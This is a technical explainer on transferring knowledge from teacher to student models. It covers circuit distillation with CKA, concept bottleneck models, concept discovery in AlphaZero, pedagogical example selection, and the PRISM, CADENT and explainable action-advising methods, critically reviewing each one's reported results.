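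The student that relies on stripes could still pass by using the corresponding neurons to represent "stripes ahead" and braking whenever they were active. Every swap on the training scenes would then have the same effect in both networks. The method constrains how the student uses a value, but which features the value responds to still depends on the training scenes.

Changing the input instead of the neurons can separate the two. *Learning to Focus* (2025) removes distracting words A from an input X and asks the student to match the teacher both with and without them:

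```
Loss = λ × KL( teacher on X, student on X )
       + (1 − λ) × KL( teacher on X without A, student on X without A )
```

If the stripes were erased from a crossing scene, the second term would penalise the student that relied on them. *MCD* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that read images and text, but identifies the evidence behind the teacher's answer instead of the distractions. The student should reach the teacher's original answer from the evidence alone, and deleting the evidence should change the student's probabilities in the same way as the teacher's. Both methods compare only outputs in the loss, so they are a more careful form of output copying. They also depend on a person or procedure choosing the right thing to erase.

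### How circuit distillation works

Copying a whole layer also copies parts unrelated to the skill. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) copies only the attention heads in a known circuit. The teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students were Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion.

The first problem is deciding which student head should learn from which teacher head, since the models differ in size. Wadhwa and colleagues ablate the relevant heads one at a time and record the accuracy that remains. They define the impact of a head as follows:

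```
student head's impact = student's normal accuracy − student's accuracy without that head
teacher head's impact = student's normal accuracy − teacher's accuracy without that head
```

Each student head is then paired with the teacher head whose impact is closest. This is meant to match heads by how much accuracy falls when they are removed, but both impacts are calculated from the student's accuracy, which cancels out when they are compared. The rule therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate. Suppose a student normally scores 0.72 and a teacher scores 0.85. If removing a student head lowers the student's score to 0.70, the ideal match is a teacher head whose removal also leaves 0.70. The student loses 0.02 and the teacher loses 0.15, so a minor head can end up learning from a major one. Even equal losses wouldn't show that two heads do the same job. The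 researchers describe the pairing as heuristic.

The second problem is comparing heads that produce lists of different lengths. Wadhwa and colleagues use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two heads arrange a batch of inputs. If the teacher's head gives similar values for two prompts and very different values for a third, the student's head should do likewise. For m inputs, let X hold the student head's values, one row per input, and let Y hold the teacher head's:

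```
K = X Xᵀ        L = Y Yᵀ
HSIC(K, L) = trace( K H L H ) / (m − 1)²
CKA(K, L)  = HSIC(K, L) / sqrt( HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L) )
```

K and L are tables of the similarities between every pair of inputs, and multiplying by the matrix H subtracts the averages. HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) measures how strongly the two tables vary together, and the division scales the result to between 0 and 1.

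If each head produces a single number per input, CKA is the squared correlation. With student values of 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts and teacher values of 1, 3 and 2, the correlation is 0.5 and CKA is 0.25. If the teacher values are instead 30, 20 and 10, CKA is 1, even though the teacher values fall as the student values rise. CKA ignores scale and rotation, including a reversal of sign, because the numbering and units of a network's internal values are arbitrary.

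The complete loss adds a penalty for each pair of heads to an ordinary loss for copying the teacher's answers:

```
Loss = answer loss + λ × sum over paired heads of ( 1 − CKA )
```

The researchers set λ to 0.5 and updated only the student's circuit heads, which were 11% to 15% of its heads.

### Results on Llama models

One task was entity tracking. Given "The keys are in Box C, the phone is in Box A", the model must complete "Box C contains the" with "keys". Guessing would score 0.14. The other was a theory-of-mind task, in which the model must work out what a character believes. For example, if Sarah leaves her book in a drawer and Tom moves it to a shelf while she is away, the model must say that Sarah thinks it is in the drawer. Wadhwa and colleagues chose these tasks because earlier studies had investigated their circuits.

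They first trained the teacher on other data that earlier work had linked to each skill, using arithmetic for entity tracking and general instructions for theory of mind. The table gives the accuracy of the complete models.

| Training | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Copy answers, all parameters | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
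| Copy answers, circuit heads only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Copy answers and match random heads | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Copy answers and match whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Copy answers and match paired heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 8B teacher | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

On entity tracking, the 3B student started thirteen points below the teacher. It closed ten of those points, compared with six when it copied only the teacher's answers. Copying the teacher's probabilities instead of its answers also gave 0.78. On theory of mind, matching paired heads closed seven points of an eighteen-point gap.

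Random pairing left the students worse than before training, so matching internal values does harm when the pairs are wrong. The whole-layer baseline, a more demanding comparison, matches the full attention output of each layer that contains a circuit head with that of the teacher's layer at the same relative depth. On entity tracking, both students scored three points higher with paired heads than with this baseline, a statistically significant difference. For the 3B student on theory of mind, the gap was two points and not significant. That gap is no larger than the difference between the two scores, 0.59 and 0.61, that the paper gives for the same 1B student in this baseline.

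Other results show the method's limits. Without the answer loss, matching the paired heads gave the 3B student 0.73 on entity tracking and 0.55 on theory of mind, close to or below its untrained scores, so internal matching helped only when combined with output copying. A 3B model given the same preliminary training as the teacher, without any distillation, reached 0.83 and 0.66, slightly better than the circuit-distilled student. For the 1B model, direct training did as well as circuit distillation on entity tracking (0.77) but worse on theory of mind (0.58 against 0.64). An engineer who has the teacher's training data and wants only accuracy may have little reason to copy circuits.

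The method also requires that someone has already found the teacher's circuit for the task, that the teacher's internals are open to inspection, and that the student has a weak version of the skill, so that there are heads to pair. The students here easily met the last condition on entity tracking, where even the untrained 1B model scored 0.68. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that ordinary distillation is still the right way to produce a generally capable small model, and suggest using their method afterwards to strengthen a particular skill.

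### Do equal similarity scores show equal computation?

A high CKA score means that two heads arrange the tested inputs similarly. It doesn't show how each head produces that arrangement or how later layers use it. In the crossing example, a head that detects pedestrians and a head that detects stripes would both be active at every crossing and inactive on open road, so their CKA on the training scenes would be exactly 1.

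Haskins and Adams criticise CKA for ignoring how much each part matters to the task, and propose a score that takes this into account. They give each head and MLP an influence between 0 and 1, which is the damage its ablation does divided by the damage from the most important part of the same model. They match each of the teacher's parts with the most similar part of the student and compute:

```
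Alignment = average over matched parts of
            similarity × ( 1 − |teacher part's influence − student part's influence| )
```

GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT2 had an agreement score of 0.95 on number sequences, although ablation reduced the student's performance four times as much as the teacher's. The score doesn't reflect this difference because the formula measures the influence of each part relative to the most important part of the same model. If removing each model's most important part lowers the teacher's performance by 40% and the student's by 80%, both parts have an influence of 1. Parts that do almost nothing in either model also count as agreeing, and there can be many of them.

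On another task, the models had to identify the recipient in a sentence with two names. GPT-2 strongly preferred the right name and DistilGPT2 slightly preferred the wrong one, yet their alignment score was 0.92. GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.77 on number sequences, even though they differ in design and are not teacher and student. The score falls when researchers add noise to the student's activity, so it detects some differences, but a student can score above 0.9 without being able to do the task.

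Interventions give stronger evidence, and Wadhwa and colleagues ran some on the 1B entity-tracking student using new prompts. Circuit distillation had raised the average CKA of paired heads from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after copying answers alone. The training directly targeted this increase, so it mainly shows that the training worked as designed. The other measurements were not training targets. In the teacher, certain heads attend from the end of the prompt to the object in the requested box. In the three pairs where the teacher's heads did this most strongly, the student's heads put 0.37 of their attention on the correct object before training, 0.44 after copying answers, and 0.56 after circuit distillation.

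The researchers then replaced the activity of individual heads with activity from altered prompts and measured how much the answer changed. If the student had adopted the teacher's circuit, the heads with the largest effects in the teacher should be paired with those with the largest effects in the student. Over 34 pairs, the rank correlation between these effects was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after copying answers and 0.55 after circuit distillation. A perfect match in rank would give 1, so the student had moved towards the teacher's way of tracking objects but had not fully adopted it.

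## The view that the teacher should pass on concepts

Circuit distillation needs two networks with similar parts. Concepts might transfer between less similar agents, since both can use the fact that a pedestrian is near even if they work it out differently.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, applied this idea to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It counts as knowledge if it is useful for a task, and as a unit if it contains nothing irrelevant. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the example of a beak, a concept that anyone who has grasped it can use to pick out the beaks of birds. The researchers test for a concept by checking whether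 one agent can pass it to another and whether the second agent then does better at a task.

A concept in this sense doesn't need a name, and people don't need to have it already. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal values, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack.

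### The concept bottleneck

Designers who already know which concepts matter can build a network whose decision depends on nothing else. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this design a concept bottleneck. One part of the network, g, turns the input x into a short list of concept values. A second part, f, receives only that list and makes the decision:

```
concept values = g(x)
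decision       = f( g(x) )
```

In one of their tests, x was an X-ray of a knee and the decision was a grade for the severity of arthritis. The concepts were ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the crossing example, the concepts might be "a pedestrian is near" and "there are stripes ahead", and f would turn their values into probabilities of braking, coasting and accelerating.

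The training data must include the correct concept values as well as the correct decisions. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them. The first is to train g and f separately, with f learning from the correct concept values. The second is to train g first and then train f on g's predictions, so that f can adapt to g's mistakes. The third is to train both at once with a combined loss:

```
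Loss = decision loss + λ × sum over concepts of concept loss
```

A small λ allows the network to bend the concepts a little if this improves its decisions.

On the X-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck had a typical error of 0.418 on the four-level scale, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. The other task was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. An ordinary network got 17.5% of the birds wrong, the jointly trained bottleneck 19.9%, and the separately trained one 24.0%. The accuracy lost by using a bottleneck therefore depends on how much of the task the listed concepts cover and how far training may adjust them.

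In return, people can intervene on the concepts. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that concept's value and see whether the grade changes. In some bottlenecks, f takes raw scores as input instead of yes-or-no values. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), researchers then switch a concept off by setting its score to the 5th percentile of the values it has taken, and on by setting it to the 95th.

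Koh and colleagues point out that such interventions require the decision to be made from the concepts alone. If a network predicts the concepts as a side task, changing a predicted concept doesn't affect its decision. If f also receives the image, it can use the image instead of the changed concept.

The bottleneck makes the decision depend on the value labelled "a pedestrian is near", but g could still compute that value from the painted stripes. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model can predict concepts accurately by relying on a misleading correlation if the test data contain it too. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A concept's value can also leak other information to f.

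### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the choices AlphaZero makes while it searches for a move, because nobody can label training data with concepts that only the teacher has.

For each position, AlphaZero's network estimates the likely result and the probability of each move. A tree search uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. It produces a preferred line of play and a record of the rejected lines, with each one's estimated value and visit count. Schut and colleagues assume there is usually a reason for the preference. The preferred line may increase something desirable, such as piece activity, or avoid something undesirable, such as losing a piece. They leave out pairs of lines that looked about equally good, because the choice between them was probably arbitrary.

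They represent a concept as a vector, which is a list of weights, one for each value in a layer of the network. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. If the preferred line increases the concept, this score should be at least as high there as in the rejected line:

```
minimise   |v_1| + |v_2| + ... + |v_d|
such that  v · z_t(preferred) ≥ v · z_t(rejected)   for every position t in the line
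```

Here v is the list of weights and z_t is the layer's list of values after t moves. For something the preferred line avoids, the researchers reverse the inequality. To keep anything irrelevant out of a concept, they minimise the sum of the weights' sizes, which pushes most of the weights to zero. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy these conditions too, so a working version must also require some gap between the two lines.

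Suppose that a layer has only three values and the required gap is 1.

| Position | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.1, −0.3 |
| After two moves | 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, −0.2, 0.1 |

The first value is higher in the preferred line both times, while each of the others is higher once and lower once. The smallest weights that work are 2, 0 and 0, which give gaps of 1.0 and 1.2, so the concept is whatever the first value responds to.

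A real layer has far more values, so many vectors can fit one pair of lines. The researchers narrow the set of possible vectors by adding rejected lines that branch off from the preferred one at later moves. They expect this to remove noise and make it less likely that a single vector mixes several concepts.

To decide which layers to search, they ran positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the resulting values spanned in each layer. AlphaZero's games spanned more directions than the human games in layers 19 and 23, so the researchers searched those layers. They used a related analysis to discard concepts that did not contain information specific to AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues say that the number of directions is only an informal stand-in for the number of concepts. Their method also misses any concept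 that the network doesn't encode as a weighted sum.

Chess players cannot use a list of weights, so Schut and colleagues express each concept through prototypes. A prototype is a position, with its solution, in which the same inequalities hold for the same vector. In one prototype, White's queen and rook are well placed to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but the researchers report that no other plan keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

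### The teachability test

In a large layer, a vector can separate a few preferred lines from a few rejected ones by chance. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. The student was a copy of AlphaZero saved earlier in training, before it had learned the concept. They trained it on prototypes of the concept, trained another copy on random positions, and compared how well the two learned to play positions that call for the concept. They filtered out 97.6% of the candidates, so most of the vectors that fitted AlphaZero's choices were not concepts by the researchers' definition.

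The student learned from the prototypes by ordinary policy distillation, with the KL divergence from AlphaZero's policy as its loss. The concept vector affects only which positions the student trains on. It does not appear in the loss, and the student never receives it.

Someone who thinks copying decisions is enough could therefore count the experiment as support, since it shows a student learning faster from well-chosen situations. But the researchers needed the concept to choose those situations, and they included random positions to check that the choice made a difference. Both views agree about the loss here, but they differ on where a good set of examples comes from.

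The comparison measures how the student plays, so the student may have learned something that happened to accompany the concept in the prototypes rather than the concept itself. Researchers could check by looking for the concept vector in the trained student and changing it. Even if the student did learn the concept, an earlier checkpoint is easy to teach because it shares the teacher's architecture and part of its training. Success with it doesn't show that a network of a different design could learn the concept.

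### Teaching four grandmasters

Teaching people is a harder test because they share neither AlphaZero's architecture nor its training. Schut and colleagues taught concepts to four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. The players tried to solve prototype positions, saw AlphaZero's moves, and then tried positions that called for the same concepts. The researchers counted how often the players found AlphaZero's moves before and after the lesson.

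The players did better afterwards. In the journal version, Schut and colleagues write that the results "suggest an improvement" and that the players' comments showed understanding and appreciation of AlphaZero's plans. In their abstract, they claim more strongly that a machine can discover and teach new knowledge at the highest human level.

The cautious wording is easier to defend because the researchers tested only four players and compared each with their own earlier performance. A player who has just studied AlphaZero's surprising moves may start to look for surprising moves in general, which would raise their score even if they hadn't grasped the particular concept. Comparing these players with others who had studied random AlphaZero positions, as in the test on checkpoints, would help show whether they had learned the concept or only to look for surprising moves.

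It is also unclear how new the concepts were to the players. Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero often combines familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They conjecture that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero is more flexible. If so, the grandmasters may have learned when to use ideas they already had.

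### Choosing examples that people can follow

The grandmasters received the concepts only through examples, and it isn't obvious that a network's examples should make sense to a person. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) studies this with two networks. The teacher is given a concept and chooses examples of it, and the student guesses the concept from the examples.

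When the researchers trained both networks together, the student guessed well but the examples looked arbitrary. The two networks can settle on any private code, such as a picture of a giraffe to stand for "dog", and it will work as long as both of them use it. Milli and colleagues prevented this by training in two steps:

1. Train the student on random examples of each concept.
2. Freeze the student, and train the teacher to choose the examples from which this student guesses best.

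In one task the concept was a rectangle and the examples were points inside it. A student that has learned from random points guesses only rectangles that contain all the points it has seen. The teacher cannot change how the student guesses, so it learns to give two points near opposite corners, as human teachers tend to do. The order of the steps matters, and so does keeping the student frozen. When the researchers did the first step and then trained both networks together, the examples were no easier to interpret than those from joint training alone.

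The procedure follows a model of human teaching by Shafto and colleagues, in which teacher and student each reason about the other:

```
P_teacher(example | concept)  ∝  P_student(concept | example)^α
P_student(concept | example)  ∝  P_teacher(example | concept) × P(concept)
```

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The first line describes a teacher that favours examples that will lead the student to infer the right concept, and a larger α makes this preference stronger. The second line describes a student that considers, for each possible concept, how likely the teacher would have been to choose these examples. The two training steps correspond to applying the second line once, with a teacher that picks at random, and then applying the first.

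Another task shows how the choice of two examples can convey a concept. Each image contains a square or a circle, in one of three sizes and three colours, with or without a border. Twelve of the images are red, and six of those have a border. Suppose the concept is "red" and the two examples are chosen at random. A quarter of the time, both will have a border. A student that considers only "red" and "red with a border", and starts with no preference, should then give "red" a probability of only 20%, because two bordered images are four times as likely under the narrower concept. The trained teacher instead showed a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. These share only their colour, which rules out the narrower concept.

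In this task, 87% of the teacher's pairs shared only the required properties, compared with 36% of random pairs and none of the pairs from joint training. For concepts that form a hierarchy, such as types of ape, the sensible strategy is to choose two animals whose smallest shared category is the concept. The teacher did this every time, compared with at most 20% of the time under joint training.

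The results with people were weaker. Milli and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether new images fitted a concept after seeing two examples. Those who saw the teacher's examples were right 76% of the time, and those who saw random examples were right 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. In a harder task with 60 people, the concept was a category of lines that came in two typical lengths. Those who saw the teacher's examples learned 18% of the concepts completely, and those who saw random examples learned 8%.

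Milli and colleagues suggest that people came to the task with different expectations from the student network's. Many people seem to have assumed that the category had one typical length, so they judged that lines with lengths between those of the two examples belonged to it. The teacher had adapted to a student network that expected two typical lengths.

AlphaZero and its earlier checkpoint did not train together to communicate, so they had no opportunity to develop a private code. But the researchers in the AlphaZero study selected concepts that a network could learn from examples, and a person with other expectations may learn something different from the same positions.

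### Matching concepts between agents

Teaching through examples still requires the student to train. In the preprint *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) tries to pass on concepts without further training. Earlier concept bottlenecks for agents that play games such as Pong used human-defined concepts, whereas PRISM derives its concepts from each agent's own representation.

The experiments use Go on a 7×7 board, much smaller than the standard 19×19. PRISM works as follows:

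1. Train each agent separately, then freeze its encoder, the part that turns a board into a list of 128 numbers.
2. Collect these lists from many positions and sort them into 64 clusters of similar lists. Each cluster counts as a concept.
3. Train a new policy for each agent that receives only the number of the cluster the current position belongs to. This policy is a concept bottleneck with 64 possible inputs.
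4. Pair each of the teacher's clusters with one of the student's, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity between cluster centres.
5. Let the student's encoder assign a position to a cluster, look up the teacher's matching cluster, and play what the teacher's policy would play there.

Pravetz trained one agent with PPO and another with DQN, both reinforcement-learning algorithms. A third agent learned through DAgger to imitate GnuGo, an open-source Go program. GnuGo was also the opponent in every test, and a random player won 3.5% of its games against it.

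| Teacher | Student | Games won by the student with the teacher's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | DQN agent | 76.4% |
| PPO agent | DQN agent | 69.5% |
| DQN agent | PPO agent | 49.8% |
| Imitator | PPO agent | 41.5% |
| DQN agent | Imitator | 38.7% |
| PPO agent | Imitator | 0% |

Pravetz counts the first two as successes. For comparison, the DQN agent won 64.1% of its games with its own bottleneck policy and 9.2% with the PPO agent's policy when Pravetz left the clusters unmatched. He concludes that transfer needs a strong teacher and a student whose encoder distinguishes between positions. He accepts that the results may depend on something specific to the DQN agent, since it was the student both times.

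Another comparison makes it doubtful that the teacher passed strategy to the student. A simpler way of matching clusters, which Pravetz also tried, assigned all 64 of the teacher's concepts to a single student concept. The resulting policy made the same choice whatever was on the board. A point can hold only one stone, so the policy presumably worked down a fixed list of moves and played the first legal one. It won 97.2% of its games, far more than either successful transfer.

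If a player that ignores the board can beat GnuGo almost every time, beating GnuGo is not evidence of strategic knowledge. Pravetz calls the 97.2% result degenerate and says absolute win rates need careful reading, but he thinks the comparisons between methods are unaffected. That is hard to accept, because a policy can do better in these comparisons just by getting closer to a fixed list of moves that works.

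The most successful teacher has the same problem. During play, the imitator's encoder put every position into one cluster, and its policy won 98% of its games with a constant strategy. Transfer from the PPO agent to the imitator failed completely because the student had only one concept to work with and passed on every turn. The 76.4% result therefore came from a teacher that used a single concept. Pravetz attributes successful transfer to a strong teacher having learned a suitable response to each of many kinds of position, which this teacher had not done.

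The matching may also contribute little. The agents' networks had the same design but started from different random weights, so there is no reason for the tenth number in one encoder's list to mean the same as the tenth in another's. The average similarity of the matched clusters was close to zero in both successful transfers (0.045 and 0.021), and Pravetz found that it did not predict success. When he paired clusters at random, the win rate averaged 48.4% but ranged from 0% to 96%, and the difference from PRISM's matching was not statistically significant. The agents and clusters stayed fixed in the main experiment, so its ten repetitions seem to have repeated only the games, not the matching. The 69.5% win rate would then come from a single matching, and it is well within the range that random matchings produced.

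Pravetz also replaced a position's concept with another one, which changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. In another test, he took an agent that otherwise won every game and made it play random moves whenever one particular concept came up, which happened in 15.4% of positions. It then won only 51.8% of its games. These results show that the decisions depend on the clusters, but the design guarantees some dependence because the policy receives only the cluster number. The experiments don't show that a cluster corresponds to an idea such as "blocking". Sorting the same positions again from a different random start also gave noticeably different clusters.

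On the Atari game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to return a ball, the method failed before any transfer took place. The PPO agent earned 15.1 points per life with its original policy and 0.3 with its bottleneck policy, the same as a random player. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on where the ball is going. Two moments can look alike, and so belong to the same cluster, even though the ball is moving left in one and right in the other. A policy that receives only the cluster number cannot distinguish them, so it can at best learn how often each action is right overall. He argues that his method suits games like Go, where different positions call for clearly different moves. Given the 97.2% result, the Go experiments are weak evidence for that claim. The Breakout result does show that a student cannot make distinctions that its concepts leave out, however good the teacher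 is.

### Passing on the value of steps in a plan

A stage in a longer task, such as having found the key, can also serve as a concept, since what the agent should do next depends on it. In *CADENT*, Alinejad, Wang and Atia (2026) use such stages to teach a student whose environment differs from the teacher's. They argue that a teacher's action probabilities help the student choose its next move but don't help it learn how to order the parts of a long task.

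Their method represents the task as a plan, which is a diagram of stages with arrows for the steps between them. In the game Dungeon Quest, the agent needs a sword and a shield to defeat a dragon, and it must find a key to open the chest that contains the sword. The researchers either supply the plan or infer it from the teacher's successful attempts. Both agents always know which stage they have reached.

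The first thing the teacher passes on is the value of each step. The teacher has an estimate of future reward for every action in every situation, and the method averages these estimates over all the cases in which an action completes the step:

```
step value  = average of the teacher's estimated future reward
              over all situations and actions that complete the step

step reward = λ₁ × step value
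```

The student receives the step reward whenever it completes the step itself. If three situations in the teacher's dungeon lead to the key, with estimates of 6, 8 and 10, the step value is 8. If λ₁ is 0.1, the student receives 0.8 for picking up the key, even if its own dungeon has a different layout.

The second thing is a set of action preferences, which the method applies as a small correction:

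```
correction = λ₂ × ( teacher's probability of the action at this stage
                    − student's probability of the action in this situation )
```

The teacher's probability here depends on the stage of the plan, not the agent's position. It can encode that an agent with the key usually goes up, but not that it should go left from a particular corner. This is coarser than policy distillation, and it could mislead a student in a dungeon where the chest is somewhere else.

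Alinejad and colleagues therefore let the student rely less on the teacher as its own estimates settle. For each action in each situation, they keep a running average V of how far the student's estimates have recently been from what it experienced. This average determines a weight w:

```
w      = 1 / ( 1 + exp( k × (V − θ) ) )

update = w × ( student's own error )  +  (1 − w) × ( step reward + correction )
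```

The threshold θ sets what counts as a high error, and k sets how sharply the weights change around that threshold. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a student whose average error is 0.8 gives its own experience a weight of about 0.05 and the teacher's guidance 0.95. Once the average error falls to 0.2, the weights reverse.

This assumes that steady estimates come from experience. But the algorithm starts with every estimate and every V at zero, so the estimate for an action the student has never tried looks perfectly steady. With the settings above, the student's own experience would then have a weight of over 0.99, and the teacher would have almost no influence until the errors grew. The effect depends on the settings and on how soon the student meets a reward, but the teacher's help could come late in tasks where rewards are rare.

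CADENT was tested in two grid worlds, a version of a standard car-control problem and a simulated warehouse. In the warehouse, the teacher learned on a 6×8 layout and the student on a 10×12 layout with the stations in different places. In Dungeon Quest, CADENT students settled at about 80 moves per attempt, while students that learned only the teacher's action preferences needed more than 120. In the car problem, CADENT students found the shortest solution by about attempt 400, while students that received only the step rewards took more than 700 attempts.

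Alinejad and colleagues write that CADENT needs 40% to 60% fewer interactions with the environment than other methods, but also that other methods need 40% to 60% more than CADENT. These claims don't agree, because the second implies a reduction of only 29% to 38%. Each result is an average over five runs.

The experiment most relevant to concepts removed one part of the method at a time, in a grid world where the agent gathers wood and makes tools. Removing either the step rewards or the action preferences slowed the students' learning. With the weight w fixed at 0.5, students learned quickly at first but ended with a worse policy. So, at least in this task, the value of a step helped the student beyond what it learned from the teacher's preferred actions. But the plan defined every stage, and the environment signalled when the student had reached one, so the student did not have to learn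 the concepts themselves. In the crossing example, this would be like giving the student a reliable pedestrian detector and teaching it only how much a pedestrian matters.

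## The view that the teacher should give its reasons

A student that can detect both pedestrians and painted stripes must still work out which one makes the teacher brake. The scenes in the crossing example fit at least four rules: brake for a pedestrian, brake for stripes, brake only for both, and brake for either. Suppose the teacher adds that it braked because a pedestrian was near. If the student takes this to mean that a pedestrian is enough, it can reject the rule about stripes and the rule that requires both. If it also assumes that the teacher gave its whole reason, it can reject the rule to brake for either, which leaves only the correct rule, to brake for a pedestrian.

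The reason helps only if the student associates the word "pedestrian" with the right thing. A student that had learned the word only from these scenes might associate it with the stripes. A language model was trained on text that uses the word in many other contexts, so it is better able to use the reason.

*Position* (2026), a paper on where businesses should and shouldn't use language models, describes what a student misses when it learns only from a teacher's outputs. It treats the teacher's policy as a sum over possible reasons:

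```
P(action | situation) = sum over reasons r of
                        P(r | situation) × P(action | r, situation)
```

Suppose one teacher treats all pedestrians alike and brakes with probability 0.70. Another judges half the time that the pedestrian is about to step out, and then brakes with probability 0.90. The other half of the time, it judges that the pedestrian will wait, and brakes with probability 0.50. Both teachers brake with probability 0.70 overall, so a student that copies the overall probabilities cannot tell them apart. The formula assumes that the reason comes before the action and helps cause it, which may not be true of the reasons a language model states.

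Reasons can also reduce the number of examples a student needs. *CoT Information* (2025) proves such a result for chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. A student that sees only answers typically needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε to get its error rate below ε, where d measures the size of the set of rules it chooses from. If the student also sees the chain of thought, the number is proportional to d/I(ε), where I(ε) measures how easily the answers and steps together reveal that a rule has an error rate above ε.

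Suppose a wrong rule gives the wrong answer in 1% of situations and the wrong reason in 50%. A student that sees only answers would need about a hundred examples, on average, to catch the mistake, while one that also sees reasons would need about two. The theorem covers only errors in situations like those in training. The rule about stripes makes no errors in those situations, so the theorem does not cover the case of the pedestrian who steps out between parked cars.

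### Paths through a decision tree

A reason can be a set of logical conditions instead of a sentence. In *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the conditions come from a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of tests on the situation. The researchers first turn the teacher's network into a tree with VIPER, an earlier algorithm based on DAgger in which the student is a decision tree. VIPER gives more weight to situations where a bad choice would be costly:

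```
weight of situation s = teacher's expected future reward in s
                        − expected future reward after the worst action in s
```

A situation where the worst action cuts the expected reward from 10 to 1 gets nine times the weight of one where it cuts the reward from 10 to 9.

The student then trains by reinforcement learning, choosing each action as follows:

1. The student checks whether the situation fits a path it has already stored. If one fits, it may take the action at the end of that path.
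2. If it doesn't reuse a path and some of the advice budget is left, the teacher may send an action together with its path through the tree. The student takes the action and stores the path.
3. In all other cases, the student follows its own policy.

To store a path, the student finds the last test that the path shares with its own tree and adds the missing tests below it. Suppose a medic in a simulated rescue has stored the rule "if there is a victim and rubble is in the way, wait". When the teacher sends "if there is a victim and no rubble, heal", the medic keeps the test for a victim and adds a branch for the case without rubble. After enough advice, its tree contains the useful parts of the teacher's. The teacher can withhold a path when it is unsure of the action, so the student doesn't memorise a doubtful rule.

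The researchers intend the student to reuse stored advice less as training goes on, which would let it outperform a mediocre teacher. The comparison in the printed pseudocode is reversed and would make reuse more frequent, but this is probably a misprint.

The experiments tested four rules for when the teacher should advise: at every step until the budget runs out, at fixed intervals, only in important situations, or only when the situation is important and the student is about to choose differently from the teacher.

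| Task | Agents | Pieces of advice | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | One player against four ghosts | 10 | 10,000 |
| Simulated football | Two attackers against two defenders | 300 | 2,000 |
| Search and rescue, 4 rooms, one victim | A medic, and an engineer who clears rubble | 100,000 | 16,000 |
| Search and rescue, 14 rooms, two victims | The same | 100,000 | 16,000 |

Students that received paths reached the teacher's reward sooner than students that received only actions under the same rules, though in football the advantage was slight. The Pac-Man result is weak evidence for the value of reasons because the game started the same way every time, so a student could benefit from reusing advice in situations it had already met.

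A more informative comparison was with three earlier methods that also store advice but reuse it only in exactly the same situation. Two of them eventually matched the students with paths in Pac-Man and the 14-room rescue, but took much longer. Stored advice was therefore more useful when it came with the conditions for using it. In the 14-room rescue, students with paths needed about 6,000 episodes, while a method in which the teacher learns when to advise needed nearly 12,000. The researchers ran that method only once because it was about a hundred times slower to train. They also tested whether students could use the paths to reject advice from a teacher trained without rubble.

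However, the reasons come from the tree, which itself learned from the teacher's network. In the crossing example, the tree-building algorithm looks for tests that separate braking from the other actions, and "pedestrian" and "stripes" do this equally well. The tree could therefore test for stripes even if the network responds to pedestrians, and the student would wrongly learn that the teacher brakes because of the stripes.

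Even with a correct path, the student would still have to discover from experience which features matter. The paths influence which actions it tries during training, but it learns its own policy from the rewards that follow. Once it stops consulting the stored tree, that policy may depend on other features.

### Rationales as a second training target

Large language models can write reasons for their answers, so a student can learn from the reasons as well as the answers. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to teach much smaller T5 models. One example is a word problem about a room 11 feet long and 15 feet wide, whose owner already has 16 square feet of carpet. The answer alone would be (11 × 15) − 16. The rationale adds that area is length times width, which a small model might otherwise need many examples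 to learn.

Hsieh and colleagues give PaLM about ten worked examples and have it write a rationale for each training question. The student learns two tasks from each question, with a label in front of the question to indicate whether it should produce the answer or the rationale:

```
Loss = answer loss + λ × rationale loss
```

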